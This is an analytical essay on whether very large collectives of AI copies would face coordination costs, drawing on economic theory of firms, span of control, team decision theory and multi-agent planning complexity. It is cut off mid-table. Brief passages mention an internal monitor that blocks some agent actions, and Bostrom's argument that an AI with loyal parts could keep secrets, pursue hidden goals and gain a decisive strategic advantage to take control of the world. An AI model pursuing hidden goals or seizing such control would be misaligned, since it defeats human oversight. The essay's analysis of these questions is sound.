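# Diseconomies of scale and coordination costs in very large AI collectives

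## What could make a very large group of AI copies inefficient?

An organisation has economies of scale when growth lowers the cost of each unit of its output, and diseconomies of scale when growth raises it. Most human organisations have both. A bigger firm spreads the cost of its buildings, machines and designs over more output, but its people spend more of the day in meetings, wait longer for decisions and can more easily pursue their own aims.

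The same question now arises for organisations made up of AI systems. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once. Each running copy is an *instance*. All instances of one model start with the same skills and general knowledge, but each has its own *context*, meaning the instructions, documents and messages available to it while it works. Many instances working towards a common goal as one organisation form a *collective*. The essay *AGIs as collectives*, which takes the word from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that collectives are likely because even a developer who trains only one system has a strong incentive to copy it many times, and copies that produce new knowledge do better if they share it. It adds that the members will need structures and norms for sharing, which bring *coordination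 costs*. These are the time and compute spent fitting workers' actions together instead of doing the work, and the errors made in the process.

An invented example shows how scale can help and then hurt. A workshop pays 1,000 a day for its premises and 100 a day for each worker. Each worker would make 10 units a day without distractions, but spends 1% of the day keeping up with what each colleague is doing.

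| Workers | Daily cost | Daily output | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 10 | 110.00 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 91 | 21.98 |
| 23 | 3,300 | 179.4 | 18.39 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 255 | 23.53 |
| 80 | 9,000 | 168 | 53.57 |

The saving on premises outweighs the lost time only up to 23 workers. With 80 workers, the shop makes less in total than it did with 23.

Suppose better tools cut the loss to 0.1% of the day per colleague. The cheapest size rises to about 90 workers, so cutting the loss tenfold increases the best size only fourfold. If the loss fell to exactly zero, there would be no best size, and the cost per unit would keep falling towards 10 as the group grew. For the best size to reach a million workers, the loss would have to fall below a microsecond a day per colleague. The example is harsh because every worker has to keep up with every other, which organisations are largely designed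 to avoid, but it shows that a very small loss can have a very different effect from no loss when the group is very large.

### Coase on the size of firms

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase gave the standard account of why firms exist and what limits their size. He asked why, if prices coordinate production as well as economists held, work inside a firm is mostly coordinated by orders. A workman, for example, moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to.

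His answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract reduces repeated negotiation, but the longer it runs, the harder it is for the buyer to specify in advance what he will want. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees, for pay, to obey directions within certain limits, and the employer can settle the details later.

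Coase offered several possible reasons why one big firm does not run all production. As a firm grows, the cost of organising each further transaction may rise. The entrepreneur may more often fail to put workers and machines where they are worth most. The firm may also have to pay more for what it uses, for instance because able people would rather head a small business than a department of a large one. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or organising it in another firm. Suppose finding and haggling over a component costs 8. If supervising its manufacture in-house costs 6, the firm makes the component. Once the firm has grown so large that supervising the next one would cost 9, it buys that component instead.

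Coase expected a firm's organising costs and its losses from mistakes to rise as its activities became farther apart and more dissimilar, and as price changes became more likely. He thought the telephone and the telegraph would make firms larger, but added in a footnote that an invention will make firms smaller if it lowers the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising. This qualification also applies to AI, since instances that lower the cost of planning inside a firm can presumably also lower the cost of searching and bargaining outside it.

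Copied AI models may lack the human wish to be one's own master. Whether a collective of them would also avoid rising organising costs and growing mistakes depends on what causes those problems. Coase identified them with what economists called "diminishing returns to management", and he admitted that his discussion was brief.

### Dai's argument and Shah's reservation

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributed most of the coordination costs in firms to people wanting different things. Many industries have large economies of scale, Dai argued, but coordination costs among humans grow faster than the number of people, which limits how large companies grow. Suppose instead that all the workers were artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, and that they were "intent-aligned" to the chief executive,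 meaning that they tried to do what the chief executive wants. Almost every internal cost that comes from differing values would then disappear, including monitoring and auditing, the effort people put into signalling their worth, and principal-agent problems, in which a subordinate uses better information to serve his own interests. Such companies could grow far larger than today's, and Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy.

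Part of the gain comes from honesty. A monopolist would like to charge each customer just under what the product is worth to that customer, which would let every worthwhile sale go through. But customers won't reveal that figure, so the monopolist sets one price and loses some customers. Copies with the same values could ask each other and get a true answer. Two merged monopolies could likewise charge each other only what the last unit cost to make.

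Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this "quite compelling" but cautioned in the comments that workers who share a goal still have different information, which takes effort to communicate. When he worked at large companies, he said, the problem was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he was at odds with the company. Explaining the full plan to everyone might take so much effort that it is more efficient to leave most workers without it, even when all of them are aligned.

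Dai thought this cost was much smaller than the cost of conflicting values, and suggested as a fallback what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division runs like a separate company and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah objected that if divisions survive or fail together, their survival no longer shows which of them does its job well. Dai answered that each could keep its own profit-and-loss account. By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other problems. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had remarked that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. Dai asked Hanson which other factors he had in mind and got no reply.

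Neither of them offered measurements. The fallback is also weaker than the original claim. If it holds, a giant company of aligned AGIs need be no less efficient than its divisions would be as separate firms, because the chief executive can always leave them alone. It doesn't show that a million instances could act on one plan, which Shah had found hard to imagine.

### A firm made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described a much bolder scenario in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He was 25% confident that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. His argument rests mainly on the fact that AI workers are digital, rather than on shared values as Dai's does.

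A company could train one outstanding AI engineer and run a million copies. Because it would spread the cost of training over all the copies, it could afford to give them very deep expertise. It could also copy a whole team that has worked well together. Patel thought copying managers would be the more radical change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set each product's strategy and review every code change. That would eliminate conflicts of interest between managers and the firm, and perhaps much of what economists call control loss, the share of a leader's intention that gets lost as orders and reports pass through layers of management.

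Patel also described a central "mega-Sundar" that would keep sending out specialised copies and merging what they learned back into itself, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. The copies would also communicate by passing each other the numerical states inside their networks, without first turning them into words. He expected "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Following Coase, he concluded that firms would probably become much larger, but not that a single firm would run everything, because internal planning still needs correction from external profits and losses.

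The essay is a thought experiment about systems that do not yet exist. According to one footnote, a conflict of interest would remain between AI executives who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know almost nothing. Another footnote suggests that instances might do better to keep exchanging word-like units, because a narrow channel forces the sender to reduce information to what matters. The essay's account of communication is its weakest part, because even if a message arrives intact, the receiver must still use compute to read it and weigh it against all the others. Patel wrote that only the number of chips limits an AI manager's bandwidth, but if extra chips are used to run more copies of the manager, each copy has to find out what the others have decided.

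On the opposing view, some coordination costs have nothing to do with the workers' motives or talents, so neither alignment nor copying removes them. The work may have to be done in a certain order, since nobody can test a part before somebody has designed it, and a change to one part may spoil another. One instance may learn a fact that another needs but doesn't have. Signals take time to travel, and two instances that need the same machine can't both have it at once. The futurist Naam interprets the experiments so far in a similar way in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. He argues that more agents in parallel solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may level off altogether. He also grants that the data are limited and that the pattern may change.

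### How large the groups are now

One company already runs more AI agents at once than most firms have employees. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a post with measurements of how much of its research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents (instances that carry out tasks with software tools) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This figure does not show that so many instances can follow one plan. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported from the same post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, with a human supervising, and did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

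Anthropic also has an automatic monitor check each of these agents' actions before it takes effect. According to Mint, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Dai lists monitoring as overhead that alignment would eliminate, but a developer that cannot take alignment for granted still has that overhead.

Managing agents also takes people's time. Inc. Russia summarised an Anthropic study of the company's own staff, which found that agents were working six times as many hours as humans by August. The share of interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and waiting for a human reply took up 80% of the time in Claude sessions. A collective without people in the loop would avoid that waiting, but other instances might well have to do the managing.

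Far larger populations could soon be physically possible. Li and Bye (*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, 2026) estimated from projected memory chip shipments that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones.

How much such a population could achieve also affects whether one project could gain what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the project could take control of the world. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* that a reader quoted under Dai's post, he argued that bureaucracy and divided loyalties hold back large human projects, and that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts might avoid some of these problems and find it easier to keep secrets and pursue hidden goals over long periods. The size of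 this advantage depends on the inefficiencies that remain. Suppose one project runs ten times as many copies as its nearest rival, and their models are equally good. If useful output grows in proportion to the number of copies, the project gets ten times as much done. If output grows with the square root of the number, it gets about three times as much done. If output levels off, the extra copies add almost nothing, and a decisive lead would have to come from a better model or some other advantage.

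## Why do large human organisations lose efficiency?

Coase said little about why the returns to management diminish as a firm grows. Some explanations concern how much one manager can keep in mind, and others concern employees' self-interest.

### How many people one manager can direct

A supervisor's *span of control* is the number of subordinates they direct. If spans are small, a large organisation needs many layers of managers. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to show mathematically that spans have to be small, in a paper reprinted in Gulick and Urwick's *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). He quoted the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought the average person works best when directing three to six others. Hamilton described a politician who took charge of munitions, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork.

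Graicunas argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only their own link to each subordinate. For a supervisor, Tom, with two subordinates, Dick and Harry, he counted six relationships. Tom deals with each of them alone, which makes two. He also deals with them as a pair, which Graicunas counted twice because Dick behaves differently when Harry is there, and Harry when Dick is there. The last two are what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which Tom must bear in mind when they work together without him.

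For n subordinates, the count has three parts:

- n single relationships, one with each subordinate
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, since each subordinate has an opinion of every other
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, since each subordinate belongs to 2^(n−1) − 1 possible groups of two or more

These add up to n(2^(n−1) + n − 1) for n subordinates, which gives 44 for four, 100 for five, 222 for six and 24,708 for twelve. Graicunas concluded that, except in routine work, nobody should supervise more than five people, and most probably only four.

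The formula greatly overstates the burden. It includes every group that could form, whether or not its members ever meet, and counts each group once for every member. Graicunas also worked out a smaller count that includes each pair and each group only once, which gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six. He preferred the larger count because he had no way to weigh different kinds of relationship against each other and thought the most inclusive figure was safest. He based his limit of four or five subordinates on a separate assumption that neither formula implies, which is that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Those are exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce.

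Graicunas made an exception for subordinates whose work is independent of each other's. A general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) makes the same exception for repetitive work at the lowest level, where a supervisor can rely on each worker's output figures. The number of people a supervisor can manage therefore depends on the work as well as on the supervisor. One person might be able to direct a hundred people packing boxes separately, yet struggle to direct five designing an engine together.

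### What gets lost between the layers

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson modelled how control loss builds up in a firm with many levels. In his model, every manager directs s people and the firm has n levels, with the chief executive alone at the top. The second level has s people, the third has s², and the lowest has s^(n−1). Only the lowest level makes the product.

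Now suppose that each time an order moves down one level, a fraction *a* of the intention behind it survives. The order takes n − 1 steps to reach the bottom, so the surviving share is a^(n−1). Multiplying the number of workers by this share gives

effective output ∝ s^(n−1) × a^(n−1) = (a × s)^(n−1).

For a firm with a million workers at the lowest level, the model gives these results:

| Span | Steps from top to bottom | Managers needed | Intention kept if a = 0.9 | Intention kept if a = 0.99 |
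|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 111,111 | 53% | 94% |
| 100 | 3 | 10,101 | 73% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,001 | 81% | 98% |

A wider span helps because an order passes through fewer people. But a manager with 100 subordinates has only a tenth as much time for each as a manager with 10, so more may go wrong at each step. Even so, a firm with a span of 100 does worse than one with a span of 10 and *a* = 0.9 only if its *a* falls below 0.81.

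Control loss limits a firm's size because adding a layer multiplies the payroll by about *s*, the number of subordinates per manager, but multiplies output by only *a* × *s*, where *a* is the fraction of the chief executive's intention that survives each step down the hierarchy. Suppose everybody earns 1, and a worker whose effort fully serves that intention produces 2. With *s* = 10 and *a* = 0.9, a firm with 100,000 workers produces about 118,000 and pays out about 111,000, including managers' wages. With a million workers, it produces about 1,063,000 and pays out about 1,111,000, so the extra layer turns a profit into a loss. If *a* were 0.99, the firm could add layers profitably until it had 58 steps, when it would employ more workers than there are atoms in the Earth. A small change in *a* can therefore determine whether control loss limits an organisation's size.

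The formula uses one number for every kind of loss, whether a worker misunderstands an order or ignores it. It also leaves out the possibility that someone notices a mistake and repeats the order. Calvo et al. found that the number of layers does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when somebody is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. An employee who never knows when the boss is looking has a reason to work steadily. Surprise inspections help much less when an employee is working hard on an order he has misunderstood.

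### Private information and lobbying

Even when subordinates understand an order perfectly, they may withhold useful facts. Suppose a plant manager knows whether his plant can make a machine for 6 or only for 10. The owner can sell the machine for 11, but knows only that the two costs are equally likely. If she offers the plant 10, she always gets the machine and earns 1, while a manager whose cost is 6 keeps 4. If she offers 6, she earns 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. She does better by offering 6, but then half the time the firm does not make a machine worth making.

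The 4 that the manager could pocket is a rent, a payment above what he needs to do the job. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, argued that private information makes a firm inefficient even when everyone in it behaves rationally, and that the cost rises with the number of layers between the person who has the information and the person who decides. A long hierarchy needs rents to function, so it may not survive in a competitive industry. In a 1990 working paper of the same title, they concluded that the cost of operating the hierarchy limits the firm's size.

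The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts described another drawback of central authority in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). When a manager can decide who gets a promotion or a budget, the people affected have a reason to spend time swaying the decision. Milgrom and Roberts called the resulting losses *influence costs*. Employees build up their credentials when they could be working, and managers make worse decisions because employees have slanted or withheld information. Rules that keep employees with a stake in a decision away from the people making it also deprive the firm of what those employees know.

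Even an honest and intelligent boss can't ignore the lobbying, because the people a decision affects often know the most about it. She also can't credibly promise to ignore it. Suppose she announces that the most productive worker will get the next promotion. Once the work is done, she would rather promote whoever has the best qualifications for the new job. Her staff foresee this and spend their time collecting qualifications.

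One remedy is to limit managers' discretion. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argued that an efficient organisation does this, especially for decisions that matter greatly to the employees affected but little to the organisation. Milgrom and Roberts gave the example of Japanese firms, which promoted largely by seniority and kept pay differences small. Employees there could take part in decisions but had little to gain by slanting them. However, such rules sometimes put less qualified people in important jobs.

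Milgrom and Roberts expected influence costs to rise as a firm takes in more activities, because its top managers can then intervene in more of them. They illustrated this with the conglomerate Tenneco, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to "ensure internal equity" in pay. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's management, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and could no longer keep Houston as a distinct unit.

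Milgrom and Roberts suggested that Tenneco's executives may not have believed warnings about cutting pay, or that employees elsewhere in the company may have wanted bonuses like Houston's. On either explanation, the trouble came from an executive's new power to intervene. But this is one failed takeover, interpreted afterwards, and it doesn't show how large influence costs usually are.

### Weaker rewards for effort

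An employee's reward for extra effort also tends to shrink as a firm grows. If five partners share profits equally, a partner whose extra work earns the firm $100 receives $20 of it, but with 10,000 employees sharing equally, each would receive only one cent. A large firm can try to pay people for their own results, but this is difficult in research and development, where an employer often cannot tell how able engineers are or how hard they are working.

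Zenger (1994), in *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, argued that small firms can offer contracts that reward performance more efficiently than large firms can, so they attract and keep abler engineers. Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), who reviewed this and related research in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance*, reported that engineers at the small Silicon Valley firms in Zenger's data also tried harder. An earlier study by Schmookler found that companies with more than 5,000 employees spent over twice as much per patent as small ones, though patents vary widely in value.

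Large firms also pay more for similar workers. Brown, Hamilton and Medoff, whose work the same review covers, put the difference at 10–15% after adjusting for skill and union membership. Some economists think the extra pay compensates for less satisfying work, but the three did not reach that conclusion.

### Evidence from large firms

Canbäck and colleagues also tested whether such costs make large firms perform worse, using data on 784 publicly traded US manufacturers with sales above $500 million. They used 1998 as the benchmark year and measured size by number of employees. They could not observe bureaucratic problems directly, so they used stand-ins. The effects in the table come from a simplified version of their statistical model.

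| Problem | Stand-in | Link to the overall measure of diseconomies | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees lose commitment | Unit labour cost | 0.21 | −0.13 on growth |
| Managers lose touch with reality | Age of the company and tenure of its leaders | 0.59 | −0.51 on growth, −0.70 on profitability |
| Incentives are weak | R&D spending as a share of sales | 0.19 | −0.39 on profitability |
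| Communication gets distorted | Number of levels in the hierarchy | 0.94 | −0.18 on profitability, not statistically significant |

A standard deviation measures how much firms typically differ, and an effect of −0.51 means that when the problem is worse by one standard deviation, growth is lower by 0.51 standard deviations. The evidence is strongest that out-of-touch managers slow growth and that weak incentives reduce profitability. Economies of scale raised profitability, with an effect of 0.46 measured the same way. Good governance and a focus on related activities also helped. Together these gains roughly offset the diseconomies, so size and performance had little overall correlation.

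The link between the number of employees and the overall measure of diseconomies was very strong (0.92). But that measure mostly tracks the number of levels in the hierarchy, which rises almost automatically with firm size and had no clear effect on performance. The largest harm appeared in old firms with long-serving leaders, which may reflect age more than size. The communication result doesn't show that messages pass through layers without loss, because firms that communicate badly may avoid adding layers. Canbäck and colleagues noted that this result may agree with Mookherjee and Reichelstein's theoretical finding that a long hierarchy need not lose control under restrictive conditions. One condition is that superiors can verify the contracts their subordinates make with the next level down.

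Firms can also organise themselves to lose less efficiency as they grow. Armour and Teece found that, between 1955 and 1968, petrochemical companies split into self-contained divisions earned about two percentage points more on shareholders' equity than those organised by function, such as production or sales.

Comparisons between firms can mislead because large firms are the ones that succeeded in the past. If 1,024 identical firms each had an even chance every year of doubling or halving in size, after ten years about one would have doubled every time and be 1,024 times its original size, although size gave it no advantage. Canbäck and colleagues reviewed several models of this kind, which reproduce the real distribution of firm sizes quite well. A large firm's good results may come from unusually able managers, whose skill hides the harm done by its size. If the firm grew by luck, its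 results may get worse when the luck ends, even if its size does no harm.

A later study of share prices and operating results has this problem too. The study, reported in the trade magazine CFO, concluded that size was more of a shortcoming than an advantage among the largest nonfinancial US companies. It began with 1,000 companies but kept only the 748 that were public throughout the 2000s, which leaves out any that collapsed or were taken over during the decade. It also sorted companies by their earnings over those same ten years, so a company that did well could move into a larger size group because of its success.

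All this evidence comes from firms that could survive at their present size. If costs rise steeply beyond some point, few firms will grow past it, so the data will contain little evidence of the rise.

### Sorting the causes

Human motives produce the rents, the lobbying and much of the weak effort. A plant manager overstates his costs because he wants to keep the difference, and an employee lobbies for a promotion because she wants the job. Dai expected these problems to disappear among aligned AIs.

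Human cognitive limits explain much of why managers have a small span of control. Graicunas began by observing that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them, and many of the relationships he counted concern how people behave in each other's company. An AI instance can take in far more text than a person can remember, and managing copies of one model may require less attention to personalities. But an instance's context is also finite, so a large enough collective would still have to divide up the reading.

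The structure of the work creates a need for coordination, whoever does it. An unselfish engineer with an excellent memory still has to find out the diameter of a shaft a colleague designed. Graicunas expected such dependencies to multiply as businesses became more specialised. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Canbäck and colleagues cite, pointed out that specialists rely on communication, and that organisations reduce the burden of communication by compressing information into codes, which loses some of the information.

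Physical limits add delays and queues, which faster equipment can shorten but not remove.

Control loss can come from any of the first three causes. A manager may pass on only part of an order because he dislikes it, because he has misunderstood it, or because he has to shorten it and drops a detail that the next level turns out to need. Williamson's *a* combines all of these, so even an accurate estimate for human firms would not give the value for AI instances that share a goal.

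The causes are also hard to separate in practice. Milgrom and Roberts described how the US Congress depends on the military for information about the military's needs. Congress cannot tell how far a spending request reflects rivalry between the services, officers' careers or real concern for national security. Milgrom and Roberts added that even if Congress knew exactly what the officers wanted, it would still have to work out what the officers know.

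## Does sharing a goal make coordination free?

Economists have studied organisations in which nobody has a private aim, so the rents and lobbying found in large firms can't arise. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, called such an organisation a *team* and began with it because it was particularly simple. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) describes a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but make different decisions, possibly based on different information. A collective of perfectly aligned instances would fit that description. Shah raised the same case against Dai, describing workers who agree on the goal but know different things.

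### One payoff, different information

Marschak and Radner set out the theory in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In a *team problem*, each member observes only part of the situation and follows a decision rule, which specifies an action for everything the member might observe. The team picks all the rules together in advance, so as to maximise

E[u(δ₁(y₁), …, δₙ(yₙ), z)].

Here z is the true state of the world, yᵢ is what member i observes, δᵢ is that member's rule, and u is the payoff all members share. E is the average over everything that might happen.

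Because the members choose their rules together, each knows how every colleague would respond to any observation, but not which observation that colleague has made. The team can also choose what its members find out and report. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* describes choosing the best rules for both information and action as "the central problem of the economic theory of teams".

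### What is a message worth?

In an invented example, instances A and B order parts every day for two factories of the same company. Demand at each factory is high or low with equal probability, independently of the other, and each instance sees only its own factory's demand. Each instance chooses one of two suppliers, North or South. If demand is high at both factories, neither supplier can fill both orders, so the instances should choose different suppliers. Otherwise they should choose the same one and share a delivery. A day when they do this correctly is worth 100 to the company, and any other day is worth nothing.

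| Demand at A | Demand at B | Right choice | Result if both always choose North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Same supplier | 100 |
| Low | High | Same supplier | 100 |
| High | Low | Same supplier | 100 |
| High | High | Different suppliers | 0 |

With full sharing, the company would get 100 every day. If the instances can't communicate and always choose North, it would average 75 a day.

No other pair of rules does better. The first two rows require A's choice under low demand to match both of B's choices. The third requires A's choice under high demand to match B's choice under low demand. All four choices are then the same supplier, which is wrong in the last row. Every pair of rules therefore fails in at least one of four equally likely cases. Tossing coins doesn't help, because it only mixes pairs of rules that each average 75 or less.

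So the company loses 25 a day even though both instances want the same outcome, understand the problem perfectly and follow the best possible rules. One report a day removes the loss. A always orders from North and tells B its demand, and B orders from South when demand is high at both factories. This daily report is worth up to 25. They could also agree that A will write only when its demand is high, so that silence means low demand. A then writes every other day on average, and each message is worth up to 50. A report from B to A would add nothing, because A's report already brings the average to 100.

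Waiting for a report can also make success less valuable. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) recounts that Marschak and Radner analysed the trade-off between complete and timely information. If waiting for A's report cut the value of a successful day to 70, the instances would do better to order from North at once.

### Longer tasks

Most work involves a series of decisions, which researchers model as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent makes an observation, which may reveal only part of the situation, and then chooses an action based on everything it has observed so far. The agents' combined actions determine their shared reward and the probability of each possible next situation.

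In 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for such a team is extremely hard, even with only two agents and a limited number of steps. Deciding whether any pair of rules, one for each agent, can reach a given total reward is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. No method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of that size, and in the worst case any method probably needs doubly exponential time. If a problem of size 5 took 2^(2^5) steps, about 4 billion, a problem of size 6 would take about 18 billion billion.

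A single agent can wait until it has observed something and then work out its best action. In a team, agent A's best action depends on what agent B would do after each observation B might have made, and B's best action depends on A's in the same way, so they can't settle any part of their decision rule without considering the rest.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle known to be hard into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one random position on an enormous grid and picks a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. The agents lose a point if they get the same position and pick different tiles, or if their positions are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together. One corner also needs a particular tile. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same flawless tiling of the entire grid. On a grid about a million squares wide, the agents learn their positions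 in 80 steps, but they need a rule that assigns a tile to each of about a trillion squares. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only need to find two tiles that fit.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) examines how much messages help teams in general. It assumes that every message arrives instantly and correctly and that members forget nothing. If messages are also free, no policy is better than always telling everyone everything, and the team's problem becomes that of a single agent who receives all the observations. The table shows how hard it is to find the best policy. The complexity classes, from presumed easiest to hardest, are P (polynomial time), NP, PSPACE and NEXP.

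| What members can observe | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the full situation | P | P |
| Together they see the full situation | NEXP | P |
| Even together they miss part of it | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference when every member already sees everything or when nobody sees anything. A team that switched off all its sensors would have an easier planning problem, but Pynadath and Tambe would expect it to earn less reward. The assumption that messages are free is also hard to meet in a collective of a million instances, because each would have to read what all the others had seen.

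### Does worst-case difficulty matter in practice?

The NEXP result applies to finding perfect rules in the hardest cases. Many ordinary tasks are much easier, as the supplier example shows. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes the same contrast for teams that decide only once. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that probably no fast method solves every case. Yet Radner had shown that linear rules are optimal if all uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the cost function is quadratic. Under a linear rule, each member only multiplies its observations by fixed numbers and adds a constant.

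Human teams face the same mathematics and usually settle for rules that are good enough, so the proof is no reason to expect AI collectives to coordinate worse than people do. It does show that intelligence and goodwill are not always enough to work out a perfect plan, because faster chips help very little against doubly exponential growth. Even a problem in P can be too large to solve in practice.

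The number of possible plans also rises steeply with the size of the team. Each instance in the supplier example has four possible rules, so two instances have 16 combinations and twenty would have more than a trillion. A large team can't check them all, so it has to use the structure of the work, for example by planning separately for factories whose orders don't affect each other.

Simple rules can also decide when to communicate. STEAM, a system for coordinating software agents, has an agent announce that the team has reached its goal if

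chance that teammates haven't noticed × cost if they haven't > cost of the message.

With a 10% chance of miscoordination and a penalty of 50, the announcement is worth sending if the penalty for sending it is less than 5. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a significant range of tasks. But calculating exactly whether to send a message can use far more resources than sending an unnecessary one. Even for this one announcement, the calculation time can grow as (S × O)^T, where S is the number of possible situations, O is the number of combinations of observations and T is the number of steps. If each is 10, that comes to 10^20.

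Members who try to improve the plan one at a time can also get stuck. Suppose two instances exchange files in an old format, and their work is worth 60. It would be worth 100 if both used a new format, but nothing if their formats differed, so neither can gain by switching alone. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that no member can improve an optimal team strategy alone, but here the same is true of the old format, which isn't optimal. Copies have an advantage here because their developer can change the rule for all of them at once.

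### Can identical copies predict one another?

One reply is that copies of the same model hardly need messages, because each can predict another's choice by working out what it would do itself. This works well for choices that depend only on shared knowledge. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) describes a game in which two agents each choose left or right, gaining a point if they match and losing one if they don't. Agents trained separately may have learned opposite conventions, while copies that follow one fixed rule and see the same thing will always match.

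*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of silent agreement in more than 20 language models. It used multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which people tried to pick the same answer as somebody else without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family agreed with each other more than a mixed group did. More reasoning did not reliably improve coordination.

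The options in one question were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people trying to match each other's answers chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, but the researchers had shuffled the options, so the models' answers differed. When told to pick the option most different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. Even a trivial difference in context can therefore make similar models give different answers, although a better instruction can sometimes prevent this.

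Being identical is a drawback when the work requires different roles. Suppose A and B have told each other that demand is high at both factories. They need different suppliers, but two copies with the same information and the same fixed rule will pick the same one. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) studied a game that rewards two agents only for choosing different actions. They had each agent draw a random number and share it with the other, and the numbers determined which agent ranked higher. Their agents succeeded every time, while the methods without this ranking stayed near 50%, the rate expected from random choice.

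This problem is easy to fix even in a very large collective. A developer can number the instances, or each instance can draw a random 64-bit number. With a million instances, the chance that any two draw the same number is about one in 37 million. But each instance still has to learn how to turn its number into a useful role. When Patil and colleagues trained two agents with three available actions and then added a third agent, their method failed.

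Facts that only one instance has seen are a harder problem. In the supplier example, B already knows A's rule perfectly, so it learns nothing more from being a copy of A. The company still loses 25 a day unless B knows the demand at A's factory. The tiling proof also covers copies, since the two agents can succeed only by following exactly the same rule.

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) formalizes this limit. In its model, an imaginary coordinator knows only the information that all members share, and gives each member a rule for acting on its private information. Copies can each work out the coordinator's rules without a real coordinator. But these rules are the best for members who don't know each other's private information, and members who follow them may still do worse than if they shared everything.

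An instance can sometimes guess a fact it hasn't seen. Suppose demand at the two factories is the same on 80% of days, with high and low still equally common. A can then order from South when its demand is high and from North when it is low, while B always orders from North. They fail only when demand is high at A and low at B, which happens on 10% of days. Their average rises to 90, and a daily report is now worth at most 10 to them, down from 25.

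Guessing works less well when the fact comes from a long investigation. If A has spent an hour testing a machine, B can't predict the result just because it would have run the same tests. B would have to run them itself, which usually takes more work than getting a message from A. Copying an instance mid-task gives the copy everything the original has seen so far, but their knowledge starts to diverge once they work on different things.

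## What does copying save on hiring and training?

A new employee usually knows little about the work so far, unlike a copy made mid-task. A human organisation has to find, choose and train each new worker and wait while they get up to speed, and it loses some of their knowledge when they leave.

### What a new employee costs

Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, used surveys of Swiss and German firms to add up the cost of filling a skilled job. These are the averages for firms that also train apprentices, each rounded to the nearest euro:

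| Cost of one new hire | Switzerland, 2016 | Germany, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Search and selection (adverts, agencies, recruiters' time) | €2,884 | €1,144 |
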